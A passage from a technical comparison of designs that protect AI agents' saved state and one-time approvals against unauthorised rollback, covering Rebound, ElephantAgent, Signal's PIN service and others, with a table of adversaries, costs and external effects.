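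Burke and colleagues tested Rebound with GitLab's system for building and releasing software. Rebound added less than a second to simple builds and less than 5% to the time complex ones took. After 100 releases, an update or rollback took half a second to a second per object. That delay is negligible for a company that releases software once a day, but it would be noticeable in an agent that saved after every message. They didn't test Rebound with agents.

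### Differences in adversary, timing, cost and external effects

| Design | Whom it guards against | What it does about old state | Reported cost | External effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's passcode store | Somebody who has the phone | Prevents its use | Dedicated hardware | The store itself releases the secret |
| Signal's PIN service | Whoever runs the servers | Prevents its use | Loses the data if too many machines fail | The service itself releases the secret |
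| Lightweight Collective Memory | Whoever runs the server | Detects it when clients return | 5% to 33% fewer requests per second, without batching | Can't reverse them |
| A server's list of used approvals | Anybody who rewinds the agent | Refuses a second use | Not measured | Stops the repeated action |
| ElephantAgent | The agent's host | Stops the agent before it acts | 2% to 7% more time on coding tasks | A crash can lead to a repeat |
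| Rebound | The cloud operator and dishonest insiders | Blocks unauthorised rollbacks and logs the others | Under a second, or under 5% for complex builds | Can't reverse them |

The designs are built for different adversaries, so they aren't direct competitors. A list of used approvals is enough to stop an employee who misuses a rewind button, but not one who can also roll back the server that holds the list. The identifier that cloud platforms use to flag a restored machine is reliable only if the host is honest.

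Detecting an attack afterwards is enough when files have diverged and people can merge them, but not when a confidential document has already gone to a former vendor. For limits and one-time approvals, an owner therefore needs to prevent the attack, or at least delay the action until others have confirmed the agent's history.

The overheads in the table exclude periods when a system stops working. ElephantAgent added 0.6 to 1.0 seconds to each coding task, but it stops completely if it can't reach its ledger. Most Signal users can upload a lost secret again from their phones, whereas an agent's owner may have no second copy of the agent's memory.

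The older solutions don't transfer completely to agents, mainly because agents' actions have external effects. In Apple's and Signal's designs, the component that counts the guesses also holds the secret, so nobody can get the secret without having their guesses counted. An agent usually keeps the count in one place while a bank makes the payment in another. Having the bank enforce the refund limit puts the count and the payment in the same place. Emails and promises often have no equivalent of the bank, because the recipient's mail server will accept a second message that contradicts the first. The owner then has to send messages through their own program that the agent can't bypass, and protect that program's records from rollback as well.
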